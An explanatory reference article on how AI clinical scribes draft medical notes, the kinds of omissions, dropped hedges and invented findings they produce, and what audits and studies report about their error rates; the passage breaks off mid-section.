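# How an AI Clinical Scribe Should Handle Omissions, Hedges and Contested Statements

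## What does an AI scribe do, and who relies on the note?

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes the speech and drafts the clinical note, the written account of the visit that goes into the patient's record. The clinician then edits and signs the draft. Older dictation software typed up what the clinician chose to dictate, whereas an AI scribe works from the conversation itself and so makes the first selection of what goes into the note. Vendors and researchers also call these products ambient scribes, digital scribes or ambient voice technology.

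Physicians use AI scribes to save time. Those in American outpatient clinics report spending nearly two hours a day on documentation outside working hours, according to research that Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) cite in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*.

### Adoption and benefits

In 2025, 73% of US hospitals used AI to document visits, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). A hospital where a dozen doctors are trying a scribe counts the same in this figure as one where everybody uses it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, a smaller share of physicians, 28%, said they used AI to help with billing codes, charts or visit notes.

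*Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) were using a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% of 1,003 British GPs were using one in August 2025. Both surveys were online and voluntary, so neither figure is a reliable national rate. In Spain, a single hospital network had logged 2.3 million uses by the time *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) was published.

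Some of the best evidence on what doctors gain comes from a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes for two months from November 2024. Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. The gain is small in seconds. Time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Physicians used the scribe in only about a third of visits, so these averages probably understate the time it saves per visit when used.

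The trial suggests that AI scribes reduce burnout but doesn't establish it. Compared with the control group, burnout scores on a scale from 10 to 50 improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla. Task load and exhaustion also fell, though for Nabla the confidence intervals on both just included zero. All of these were secondary outcomes, measured by surveying physicians who knew whether they had a scribe. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a later review that includes 13 scribe studies, still rates the certainty of the evidence as limited. A comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians found modest time savings. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, one of the researchers thought these savings were unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout.

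In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, physicians in both scribe groups said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed. The trial also recorded one mild safety event.

### From sound to signed note

A scribe turns sound into a note in stages, and each stage works on the output of the one before it. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that a later stage can therefore carry forward or even compound whatever an earlier one missed or distorted.

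An AI scribe starts with a recording of the consultation. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell et al., 2026) describes an English pilot in which the clinician greeted the patient, asked for consent and switched on a phone or desktop computer. The microphone converts sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Because the scribe receives only sound, it misses a patient pointing to the sore spot, a lump the doctor feels but doesn't mention, and any reasoning the doctor does silently. Clinicians in the pilot therefore learned to speak their findings and thoughts aloud. One GP did so "as if there was a ghost in the room" and felt more robotic as a result.

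Video can help an AI scribe leave out less. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) describes a scribe that used video of simulated medication histories and omitted 10 of 2,160 items. It got another 36 wrong, including a prawn allergy that it recorded as "no known allergy".

Speech recognition then converts the stored signal into text. The software picks the words that best fit the sound and the patterns in its training data, but several wordings may fit when speech is fast, accented or overlapping. Missing one small word can reverse a statement's meaning. Derksen and colleagues mention clinicians' reports of "did" appearing in place of "did not". Kuhn cites research on home visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients.

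Anderson and colleagues measured how many such errors reach the note. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes, four of which supplied transcripts, and compared those transcripts with professional ones. The transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, and about a fifth of those errors reached it. The researchers suspect that the language model that drafts the note corrects some of the rest, thanks to its training. Such corrections help, but they are still guesses at what somebody said. Drug names seem to be a weak point, since many of the medication errors in the notes appeared to start in the transcript.

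The software must also work out who is speaking. It groups stretches of speech by voice and gives each voice a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. If it assigns the wrong role, the note can be false even when every word is transcribed correctly. For example, it might record a doctor's question about chest pain as a symptom the patient reported, or a mother's diabetes as her son's. Identifying speakers is harder when more people are in the room, and 38% of the scribe users surveyed by Blease and colleagues saw more errors when several patients or carers were present.

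Drafting changes the material most. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation, receives the transcript and instructions about the note's format. In the test by Anderson and colleagues, an average visit of 13 minutes became a note of about 440 words, so most of what people said was left out. *For the record* (2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which should be faithful to what people said, from writing the record, which takes judgement about what is relevant and what the writer can safely omit.

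Kuhn lists several errors of judgement, including denied symptoms recorded as present, more certainty than the conversation supports, and early statements kept after the speaker corrected them. The most serious error that Anderson and colleagues found was the opposite of overstated certainty, a firm plan recorded as tentative. It was the only error in the study that the raters thought could kill a patient. In a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis, the clinician planned to admit the patient immediately and give 4.5 g of a named antibiotic. In the draft from one free product, which did worst overall, admission was only being considered and antibiotics would wait until tests confirmed an infection, with no drug or dose given.

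The clinician then checks the draft, corrects it and, if the scribe has no link to the electronic record, pastes it in by hand. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 41% of users corrected nearly every draft, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. Clinicians in the English pilot had to add missing doses and relevant history, as well as details that nobody says aloud, such as reimbursement codes. Anything they fail to add at this stage stays out of the note. Signing the note makes the clinician responsible for all of it. The recording, transcript and draft may remain on a vendor's or hospital's servers after the note is signed, and Kuhn warns that they can become relevant in a lawsuit.

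### The parts of a note

Clinical notes tend to follow a fixed order, and one common format is SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment and plan). The subjective part is the history, which covers what the patient or a relative reports about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines. The objective part records what the clinician saw, heard, felt or measured during the examination, along with test and scan results. The assessment gives the clinician's view of what is wrong, and the plan sets out what should happen next.

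These headings carry information that the sentences under them leave out. A clinician doesn't need to write "the patient reports" before every symptom in the history, because the heading already attributes them to the patient. "No fever" in the history means that the patient has not noticed one, while under "examination" it means that somebody checked. A second doctor may reasonably skip a check that a colleague has already made, but would be less wise to skip one based on the patient's impression.

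A scribe can therefore change what a statement means by moving it to a different section of the note, even if the wording stays the same. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) found errors of SOAP structure in three of the six products tested. Invented findings are more harmful under "examination" than almost anywhere else. In one of Anderson and colleagues' simulated visits, the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the clinician observed lethargy, a sign of an altered mental state. One scribe left out the lethargy. Another described the patient as alert, and a doctor reading that would assume that a colleague had examined the patient and found nothing wrong.

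Test results are mostly in the electronic record, so a scribe without access to it has only the results that somebody reads aloud. At one hospital clinic in the English pilot, a clinician copied the medical history, current medicines and test results across by hand. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, some drafts failed to draw the history and findings together in the assessment, even though the clinician had stated the suspected diagnosis and the reasoning aloud.

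### The readers

The first reader is often the clinician who signed the note, who returns to it months later for a reminder. A GP in the study by Cresswell and colleagues complained that reading up on the last consultation took five minutes with the scribe's notes, compared with 20 seconds with the GP's own brief ones. A hospital clinician doubted that a letter worded by the software would help them remember the patient at all.

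Other clinicians who read the note were not there when the patient was seen. A specialist who receives a referral, or a nurse taking over a shift, needs to know what the first clinician found and decided, and how sure that clinician was. Medical secretaries turn the same text into referral forms, and one secretary in the pilot thought there might be 50 types. Patients also read their notes and need to recognise their own account in them.

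Payers look for diagnoses and completed services, worded to match a billing code. If a note records a planned procedure as done, someone may pay for a procedure that never happened. British practices earn part of their income through a quality scheme that depends on correct coding, and staff in the pilot worried about whether the scribe's notes would contain the right terms. In the United States, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) examined whether scribes change physicians' revenue and the number of claims that insurers deny. One physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) valued the tool for taking notes but found that it could not produce a final note fit for billing.

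Courts need to establish who said what and what the clinician knew at the time. Several practitioners in the English pilot liked the scribe because the extra detail might protect them if a case arose. But a note long enough for a lawyer is usually too long for the next appointment, when the GP wants to be finished with it in 20 seconds, and no software setting will suit both.

Finally, other software relies on the note. Richwine and colleagues found that 45% of US hospitals use AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the patient's chart, 33% to summarise the chart when one nurse hands over to another, and 30% to write requests for an insurer's prior approval of treatment. If the first draft drops the word "possible" from a diagnosis and the clinician misses the omission, a program that relies on that note cannot restore the word, because it has no memory of the visit and cannot check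 with the doctor.

### Four classes of error

Researchers need a common way to classify errors in order to compare scribes. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) used four classes. The examples come from the physicians who checked the study's drafts.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out key information | The examination section does not specify which ear |
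| Addition | The draft contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | The patient has had no flare-ups for a while, but the draft has the patient taking a medicine for them |
| Wrong output | The draft gets something wrong | The draft links the contrast (a dye used in scans) to the wrong test |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but does not suit the clinical context | The draft dwells on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit |

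Hose, Ratwani and colleagues (2025), at the same institute, built a broader system for classifying generative AI errors in medicine, which separates errors in a model's input from errors in its output. In *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, they tried it on medical chatbots and a scribe. The scribe made 66 errors in 11 simulated visits, and reviewers rated 45% of them moderately significant for care and the rest minor. Both the total and the share of omissions match one of the two products in the study by Biro and colleagues, so the two papers probably describe the same notes and should not count as separate evidence.

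The four classes are easy to apply when a draft leaves out an ear or muddles a test. They fit less well when a draft turns "it might be gout" into "gout". A reviewer could class that as wrong output, or could let it pass because gout did come up in the visit. The definition of omission also depends on the word "key", so two careful reviewers can agree on everything that happened in a visit and still disagree about which parts the note needed.

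## What makes a note faithful to the visit?

People who disagree about whether a note is accurate often mean different things by "accurate". There are three standards they might have in mind, and a note can meet any one of them and fail another. A note is true of the patient if it matches the facts about their body and life. It is supported by the visit if each line reflects something that somebody said or did there. It is adequate for the next reader if it gives them what they need to continue the patient's care without having been at the visit.

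### True, supported, adequate

Doctors wrote unsupported lines in their notes long before AI scribes existed. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) followed nine emergency physicians in training through 180 visits. The physicians thought they were in a time-and-motion study. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems that the notes described as examined, counting only descriptions an observer could check. Recordings confirmed 38.5% of the symptom groups that the notes listed as discussed. That figure was 54.2% when the researchers excluded a stock phrase declaring everything else negative.

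The unsupported lines tended to concern parts of the body unrelated to the complaint. For patients with abdominal, urinary or genital problems, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals. Most of those patients probably had normal ears, so the notes may have been largely true. They were still misleading, because a reader would assume that somebody had done the examination.

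AI scribes produce the same fault in a different way. For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. One scribe still drafted a physical examination section describing the rash. The description may have been right, but it came from the patient's account, not from an examination.

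A line in the note can also be untrue even though the conversation supports it. Suppose a patient tells the doctor that he takes 5 mg of a drug, but the label on the bottle reads 10 mg. If the scribe writes "takes 5 mg", the note matches the conversation but records the wrong dose. "Says he takes 5 mg" is accurate whatever the label reads, and a pharmacist can see from it that the dose may need checking. This is the main use of attribution, which means showing in the note who made a statement.

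Some notes are true and supported but of little use. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms were "suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". The draft note kept the resulting advice but left out the diagnosis, so the next doctor would find a plan with no reason for it. A scribe can also make the opposite error and fill a gap that readers would want filled. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Fox and colleagues point out that this could lead somebody to withhold aspirin in a suspected heart attack. Writing "answer inaudible" would at least have prompted somebody to ask again.

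A scribe can't examine the patient or check the medicine labels at home, so it is fair to judge it on support and adequacy, and to leave the clinician who signs the note to decide whether it is true.

Guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, gives some idea of what "adequate" means. The GMC wants a proportionate level of detail. Its *Good Medical Practice* (2024) says records should usually include relevant findings, treatments "proposed, provided or prescribed", and decisions, including decisions to do nothing. They should also cover any patient concerns that might matter to later care, and whether anyone addressed them. A record that names the right drug but doesn't make clear whether the doctor proposed or prescribed it fails the next reader. The GMC's *Recording decisions* adds that the record must show who is making each decision.

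### A four-part test

The following test is this reference's own synthesis of these standards, and nobody has validated it. For each statement in a note, the scribe must keep four things:

- Who said it. One clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and a scribe in the study by Fox and colleagues recorded the advice as given that day.
- What they said. Another draft swapped the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps for nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
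- How certain they were. People get this wrong too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis in a clinician's own note.
- Where it ended up. A statement may be reported, observed, planned, done, withdrawn or disputed, and sometimes two of these at once. One patient still had to arrange an electrocardiogram with reception, but the draft had the clinic performing it that day.

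The note doesn't have to state what its section headings already convey. The test applies only to what is in the note, so finding omissions requires a separate question.

### An invented visit and a bad note

A 58-year-old man sees his doctor about aching legs. They complain briefly about the roadworks outside. Six weeks ago he started atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug (a statin), and he says the aches "maybe" began after that. The doctor doubts the statin is the cause because the dose is low. He still thinks it could be, and they don't settle the question. She doesn't examine him during the visit. She suggests an X-ray of his legs, then immediately says a blood test would be more useful instead. She orders a test for creatine kinase, a protein that leaks out of damaged muscle, and tells him to keep taking the statin until the result is back. As he leaves, he mentions that he has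 been drinking more since his divorce, and she says she is sorry to hear it.

The scribe drafts this:

> History: 58-year-old man with myalgia in both legs, which began after he started atorvastatin six weeks ago. Alcohol misuse since divorce.
>
> Examination: Alert, in no acute distress.
>
> Assessment: Statin-induced myalgia.
>
> Plan: X-ray of both legs and creatine kinase ordered.

The draft is fluent, and a busy doctor could easily sign it. "Myalgia" is the medical word for muscle pain, so that part is fine, but the rest has six faults.

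| In the note | In the visit | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "began after he started atorvastatin" | He said "maybe" | Hardening: the scribe dropped his hedge (a word that commits him less than fully) and made a tentative statement a fact |
| "Alcohol misuse" | He said he was drinking more, and nobody asked how much | Editorializing: the scribe added a judgement that nobody expressed |
| "Alert, in no acute distress" | Nobody examined him or remarked on how he looked | An examination finding without an examination |
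| "Statin-induced myalgia" | He suspected the statin, the doctor doubted it, and they did not settle it | A contested statement entered as the doctor's diagnosis |
| "X-ray of both legs … ordered" | The doctor proposed an X-ray and dropped the idea in the next breath | A withdrawn option recorded as an order |
| Nothing | The doctor told him to keep taking the statin until the result came back | Omission |

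The faults are worse together. A second doctor who finds a diagnosis of statin-induced muscle pain, and no instruction about the statin, may well stop the drug. That would reverse what the first doctor asked for, based on a diagnosis she never made.

### When is leaving something out an omission?

The draft also leaves out the roadworks, which is fine because an omission matters only if it would change what a reader does or believes. Omitting the instruction to keep taking the statin clearly matters. Omitting the doctor's doubt matters too. It might not change what anyone does this week, but it will lead a reader to believe that the cause is settled.

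The man's drinking is also relevant, because heavy drinking can damage muscle on its own and can make muscle problems on a statin more likely. The divorce is less clearly relevant. It may help his own doctor understand the drinking, but it is of no use to whoever takes the blood sample. How much of such a remark to record depends on how sensitive it is as well as how relevant.

What makes a note faithful depends on who it is for, and even for a given reader, judgements of which details matter are unstable. In the companion paper by Fox and colleagues, two AI models graded the importance of the same details and barely agreed beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.66, but that comparison used a different pair of models and different details, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. Under the rubric, a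 fact is critical if getting it wrong would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if losing it only makes the record worse, and peripheral if there is no plausible consequence. A clinic that wants consistent notes would do well to write its own rubric before it starts counting omissions.

A checker can also be too strict. Fox and colleagues used AI models to write fact sheets listing the facts that each transcript establishes. Without the merely contextual items, the sheets averaged 24.8 to 32.6 core facts per consultation, depending on the source of the transcripts. Sheets written by people averaged 24.1. The researchers accept that their standard is stricter than adequate documentation requires, because a concise note can properly omit some of these facts.

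Notes written by humans also leave out a lot. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared notes with recordings of 49 visits in the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Only 31 notes accurately reflected the issues that patients raised, and only 21 accurately reflected the issues that clinicians raised. Most notes lacked some aspect of the visit. This is a low standard for a scribe to meet. However, a missing aspect is not necessarily an omission in the sense used here, since some of what those clinicians left out may not have belonged in the note.

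### May a scribe infer?

The strictest rule allows a note to contain only what the transcript states. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rule misunderstands what doctors do when they write. The researchers, who work for the vendor Augnito, used a second language model to check AI-written notes against 100 transcripts. When they told this LLM judge to mark anything not directly stated as a hallucination, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. They then told it to accept paraphrases and any "medically reasonable inference", and gave it reference material on medical terms, diagnoses and drug names. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged.

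Part of that drop is easy to accept. The literal judge had wrongly objected to "emesis" where the patient said vomiting, and to lisinopril where the patient said Zestril, a brand name for the same drug. It had also missed a penicillin allergy because it was in a different section of the note. A strict standard can allow synonyms without allowing new diagnoses.

The main dispute is over whether a note may include conclusions that nobody said aloud. Vachhani and colleagues argue that doctors routinely document a working diagnosis without naming it aloud, and that a developer who penalises such inferences will train a model to leave them out. The resulting note might match the transcript perfectly but be clinically incomplete. Under their rule, the judge must still flag a drug, dose or duration with no equivalent in the transcript, a procedure or test that nobody mentioned, a diagnosis that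 the symptoms don't support, and any contradiction.

This argument is reasonable, but the paper's own sample note weakens it. The patient has burning stomach pain and takes ibuprofen daily. The doctor orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers but never names a diagnosis. The note's assessment is "Peptic ulcer disease", without the "likely" that appears in the paper's example of a valid inference. The judge accepted this assessment partly because of the family history, which is only that the patient's father had "stomach problems, ulcers I", where the transcript breaks off. The judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, though the transcript contains no vital signs. It accepted a possible referral to a specialist because guidelines would support one.

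Smaller changes in the same note all make it sound more certain. Pain that "sometimes" wakes the patient does so "frequently" in the note. About fifteen years of smoking became a "15 pack-year history", although pack-years are years multiplied by packs a day and nobody had said how many packs. To show that the lenient judge still works, the paper uses two much cruder errors, an invented family history of colorectal cancer and an invented sulfonamide allergy, neither of which is in the printed note.

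The match with human annotators is weaker evidence than it looks, because two reviewers can each flag about a tenth of the claims but flag different ones, and the paper gives no claim-by-claim agreement. Fox and colleagues found that changing only the review instructions can change an error count dramatically, and they decline to treat either standard as the correct one.

Neither rule works well for the man with the aching legs. A judge who looked only for stated words would correctly reject the diagnosis, but would also object to "myalgia", which is harmless. The same judge might pass the X-ray, because the doctor did say "X-ray", and "began after he started atorvastatin", which differs by one word from what the man said. The lenient rule would accept "Statin-induced myalgia" as a sound inference, since aching muscles after starting a statin fit the textbook description. But it would also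 accept "leg pain, unlikely to be statin-related", because the doctor said something close to it. A rule that can accept two opposite assessments of the same visit doesn't establish what the doctor thought. Neither rule would catch the missing instruction about the statin, because both check only what is in the note.

Medical translation passes the four-part test because it leaves the speaker, content, certainty and status unchanged. An unspoken diagnosis in the assessment fails because the heading attributes it to the clinician. A wrong but plausible diagnosis is also among the easiest errors to miss in a draft. Vachhani and colleagues could fairly reply that the clinician can delete a wrong guess when reading the draft, but that is true of every error. A scribe could instead put its suggestion outside the note, labelled as its own, and let the clinician decide whether to adopt it.

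British regulation gives vendors a further reason to keep the two apart. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, its guidance on when scribes count as medical devices. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* reproduces the guidance's example of a scribe that is not a device, which its maker does not intend to supply information "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". Products intended to support diagnosis do fall under device rules, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). The distinction depends on intended purpose, so a stray inference wouldn't turn a summariser into a device. A vendor that advertised unspoken diagnoses as a feature would find it harder to argue that its product is not one.

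### No note is neutral

The Royal College of Physicians objected that even a scribe that only summarises is an "inference machine", because summarising involves deciding what is important enough to include (RCP's response to the guidance). Scholars in the humanities and medical ethics had already made this point more broadly.

In *Clinician as editor* (*The Lancet*, 2024), Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues argue that the clinical note has never been a technical record, although vendors treat it as one. Early nineteenth-century records were long stories about particular patients. Forms and shared terminology later replaced those stories, but now that patients can read their notes, the wording again affects the relationship between patient and doctor. With an AI scribe, the clinician becomes the note's editor instead of its author. They want clinicians to learn to preserve the contradictions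 and ambiguity in what patients tell them, which generative models are likely to smooth into a coherent story. One of the four writers, a doctor piloting a scribe, had seen it confuse the clinician's story with the patient's and add its own diagnostic suggestions.

Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, call a scribe an epistemic agent, meaning that it helps produce knowledge, because it selects, arranges and words what later readers will rely on. They add that current systems lack intentions and are not full agents, so any agency they have depends on the people who design and use them. They also warn of "hallucinated compliance", in which a scribe inserts a standard section about something that nobody discussed or did. A small example would be writing "Alert, in no acute distress" when nobody had assessed this.

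Ostherr, Engebretsen and Woods, also writing in *The Lancet*, describe scribes as "narrative technologies". According to Durham University's account of their article, they think a scribe works more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer. Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?* reports their concern that AI notes can strip out a patient's hesitancy, and that patients who sense this may start to hold things back. They argue only that these things could happen, and the article's priorities include long-term research to find out whether they do.

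The invented note shows why the argument about coherence matters. In the note, a drug causes a pain, the doctor diagnoses it and tests follow. The visit was less tidy, with a suspicion, a doubt and a test that might help to settle the matter. A scribe should therefore record unresolved questions as unresolved. Someone at the clinic should also know the instructions that determine what counts as relevant and be able to change them, because they amount to editorial policy.

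Some selections are still more faithful than others. The doctor decided against the X-ray, so recording it as "ordered" is inaccurate under any theory of narrative. Comparing the scribe to a second clinician doesn't entitle it to opinions about the patient, because it can't examine him or answer for a mistake.

Keeping every word has problems too. Ursin and Salloch point out that notes have always been selective and that doctors rarely recorded small talk. They see value in preserving patients' own words, but also risks to privacy and security, and legal trouble if a stored transcript differs from the signed note. As a compromise, they propose a "contestability window", a limited period in which a recording kept with the patient's consent can be checked before it is deleted. If the man with the aching legs read his note the following week, he could still use the recording to show that he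 had said "maybe".

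## How often do scribes omit and invent, and why do the counts differ?

Researchers who audit AI scribes agree that the drafts leave things out and include things nobody said, but their error rates vary widely. Omissions make up more than 80% of the errors in one audit and 23% in another. One team found at least one error in 70% of drafts, and another did in 31%. Some of the difference comes from the software, and much of the rest comes from how each team looked for errors, what it counted as an error, and what it divided the total by.

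### Audits of simulated visits

Biro and colleagues began with recordings of 11 real outpatient visits, which a senior physician edited into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's while one of two commercial scribes recorded them. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 drafts. The residents then searched the drafts for errors, and two reviewers classified the errors.

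The 44 drafts contained 127 errors, or 2.9 per draft, and 31 drafts (70%) had at least one. The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but omissions accounted for 83% of the first product's errors and only 54% of the second's. The second product more often included text that was irrelevant or in the wrong place. The scripts and the review process were the same for both products, so this gap probably reflects a real difference between them.

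Anderson and colleagues searched for errors more systematically. Two clinical experts had listed the key facts for each of 14 simulated visits, and raters checked the notes from five scribes against these lists. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong, or 16.4 errors per visit. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors.

That is more than five times as many errors per note as Biro and colleagues found, but the scribes were not necessarily five times worse. A resident reading a draft reports whatever they notice, whereas a rater with a list has to account for every item on it. A list of expected facts also makes omissions easier to count than fabrications, because an invented fact may not match any item.

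Which facts went missing depended heavily on the product. Of the key facts, 35.8% were recorded correctly by all five scribes and only 4.3% by none. For the other 60%, at least one scribe succeeded and at least one failed, working from the same recording. Most of these errors were therefore avoidable with the technology of the time.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven products on eight short consultations between actors. Omissions made up 83.8% of errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3%, and hallucinations (the usual word in this research for fabrications) 7.8%. The study defined omission broadly, as any clinical detail that came up in the consultation but not in the summary. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across products.

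Two other results from this study may help explain why scribes leave things out. Each product wrote summaries of roughly the same length whether the consultation lasted five minutes or eleven, so it had to leave out more of a longer conversation. However, longer summaries did not have significantly fewer errors, so length can't fully explain the errors. The scribes did best on a headache consultation in which the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan, with a median of no errors. They made a median of five errors on a consultation about a rash that the clinician was unsure about and wanted to investigate further. The researchers suggest uncertainty as one possible reason, but eight scenarios are too few to separate it from the other differences between the consultations.

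### An audit of real visits

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe with their own patients for two months in 2024. They created 7,545 notes with it and assessed 356 of the drafts.

The physicians reported omissions in 18% of these drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. They also reported what the survey called accidental inclusions in 9.3%, where the scribe misstated something that was actually discussed or attributed it to the wrong person. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Some drafts had more than one kind of error, and the physicians found no errors in 68%.

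In the survey, physicians reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included. That is close to the definition of omission a working clinic needs, and the physicians had been at the visits. But they could report only what they remembered, typically about four hours later, and they spent a median of 38 seconds entering an assessment. They had also volunteered to try the scribe. The true rates are probably higher, at least for omissions.

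### The census of August 2026

The most detailed audit so far is by Fox and colleagues, who call it a census. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, identified only as A, B and C. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40 themselves. Scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation, in different formats. In total, the scribes produced 565 notes.

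AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one known type of error on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check further. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute these, using the full note and transcript. Both were instructed to reject a proposed error if rejecting it was at all defensible. A third model decided the cases where they disagreed.

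About one in ten proposed errors survived, 618 in all. They were in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes could find the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.

Omissions were only 23.1% of the findings. Wrong output made up 33.5% and additions 29.3%, with misplaced text and findings that fitted no class making up the rest. The researchers also grouped the findings by subject, and these were the five largest groups:

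| Group | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication lists | 111 | 47 | 33 | The clinician recommended up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
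| Spoken diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | The note gave the advice for gastroenteritis without the diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | Pain that "started yesterday" began "mid-morning on August 9, 2026" |
| Examinations during remote consultations | 42 | 13 | 10 | The note described a rash as an examination finding after a telephone call |

The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A, in both of its note formats, so they probably reflect one company's design. The invented examinations came from the other two products, each of which made this error repeatedly. In all ten of those consultations, the transcript shows that nobody could have examined the patient. The researchers don't know how many of the other consultations were remote, so they can't say how often a telephone call leads to an invented examination.

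Some smaller groups also concerned measurements. A patient recalled an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of about 7.7%, and the note recorded 7.0%. A temperature that a patient had taken at home appeared among the clinic's own observations as 13.7°C, which is far below normal body temperature. In other groups, notes recorded plans as completed acts, or recorded that patients had denied symptoms they had in fact reported.

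### What the census can and can't establish

None of the three scribes had access to a patient record. A scribe in a real clinic often gets the patient's name, sex and appointment date from the record, so it has less need to guess them. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. The rate for a scribe connected to a record could be higher or lower than that, since the record could introduce new errors or prevent others.

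The overall figure also depends on the mix of consultations. The share of notes with an error was 43.4% for the British recordings and 28.3% for the American ones. It was lower still for the consultations that the researchers wrote, including 30 in which they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. The share also varied by product, from 21.3% for Scribe A to 42.3% for Scribe C. The researchers decline to rank the products because Scribe A received written transcripts while the others received audio.

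Clinicians checked only a small sample of the models' decisions. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 findings, and a clinician from outside the study upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 proposed errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. Across both exercises, they dismissed only one of 46 items. The models may have been much stricter than a clinician would be, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

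The true number of errors is also unknown, because the count includes only errors that at least one of the twelve passes proposed. The study had no clinician-written notes for comparison. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that evaluation is hard. However, they published their prompts, findings and verdicts, so others can test the method.

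### The same notes under a different standard

Fox and colleagues also tested the census's own method, and this experiment may be its most useful result. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, changing only the review instruction. The model now had to keep a proposed error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

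Under the strict instruction the model had accepted 9.3% of the proposed errors. Under the lenient one it accepted 79.0%.

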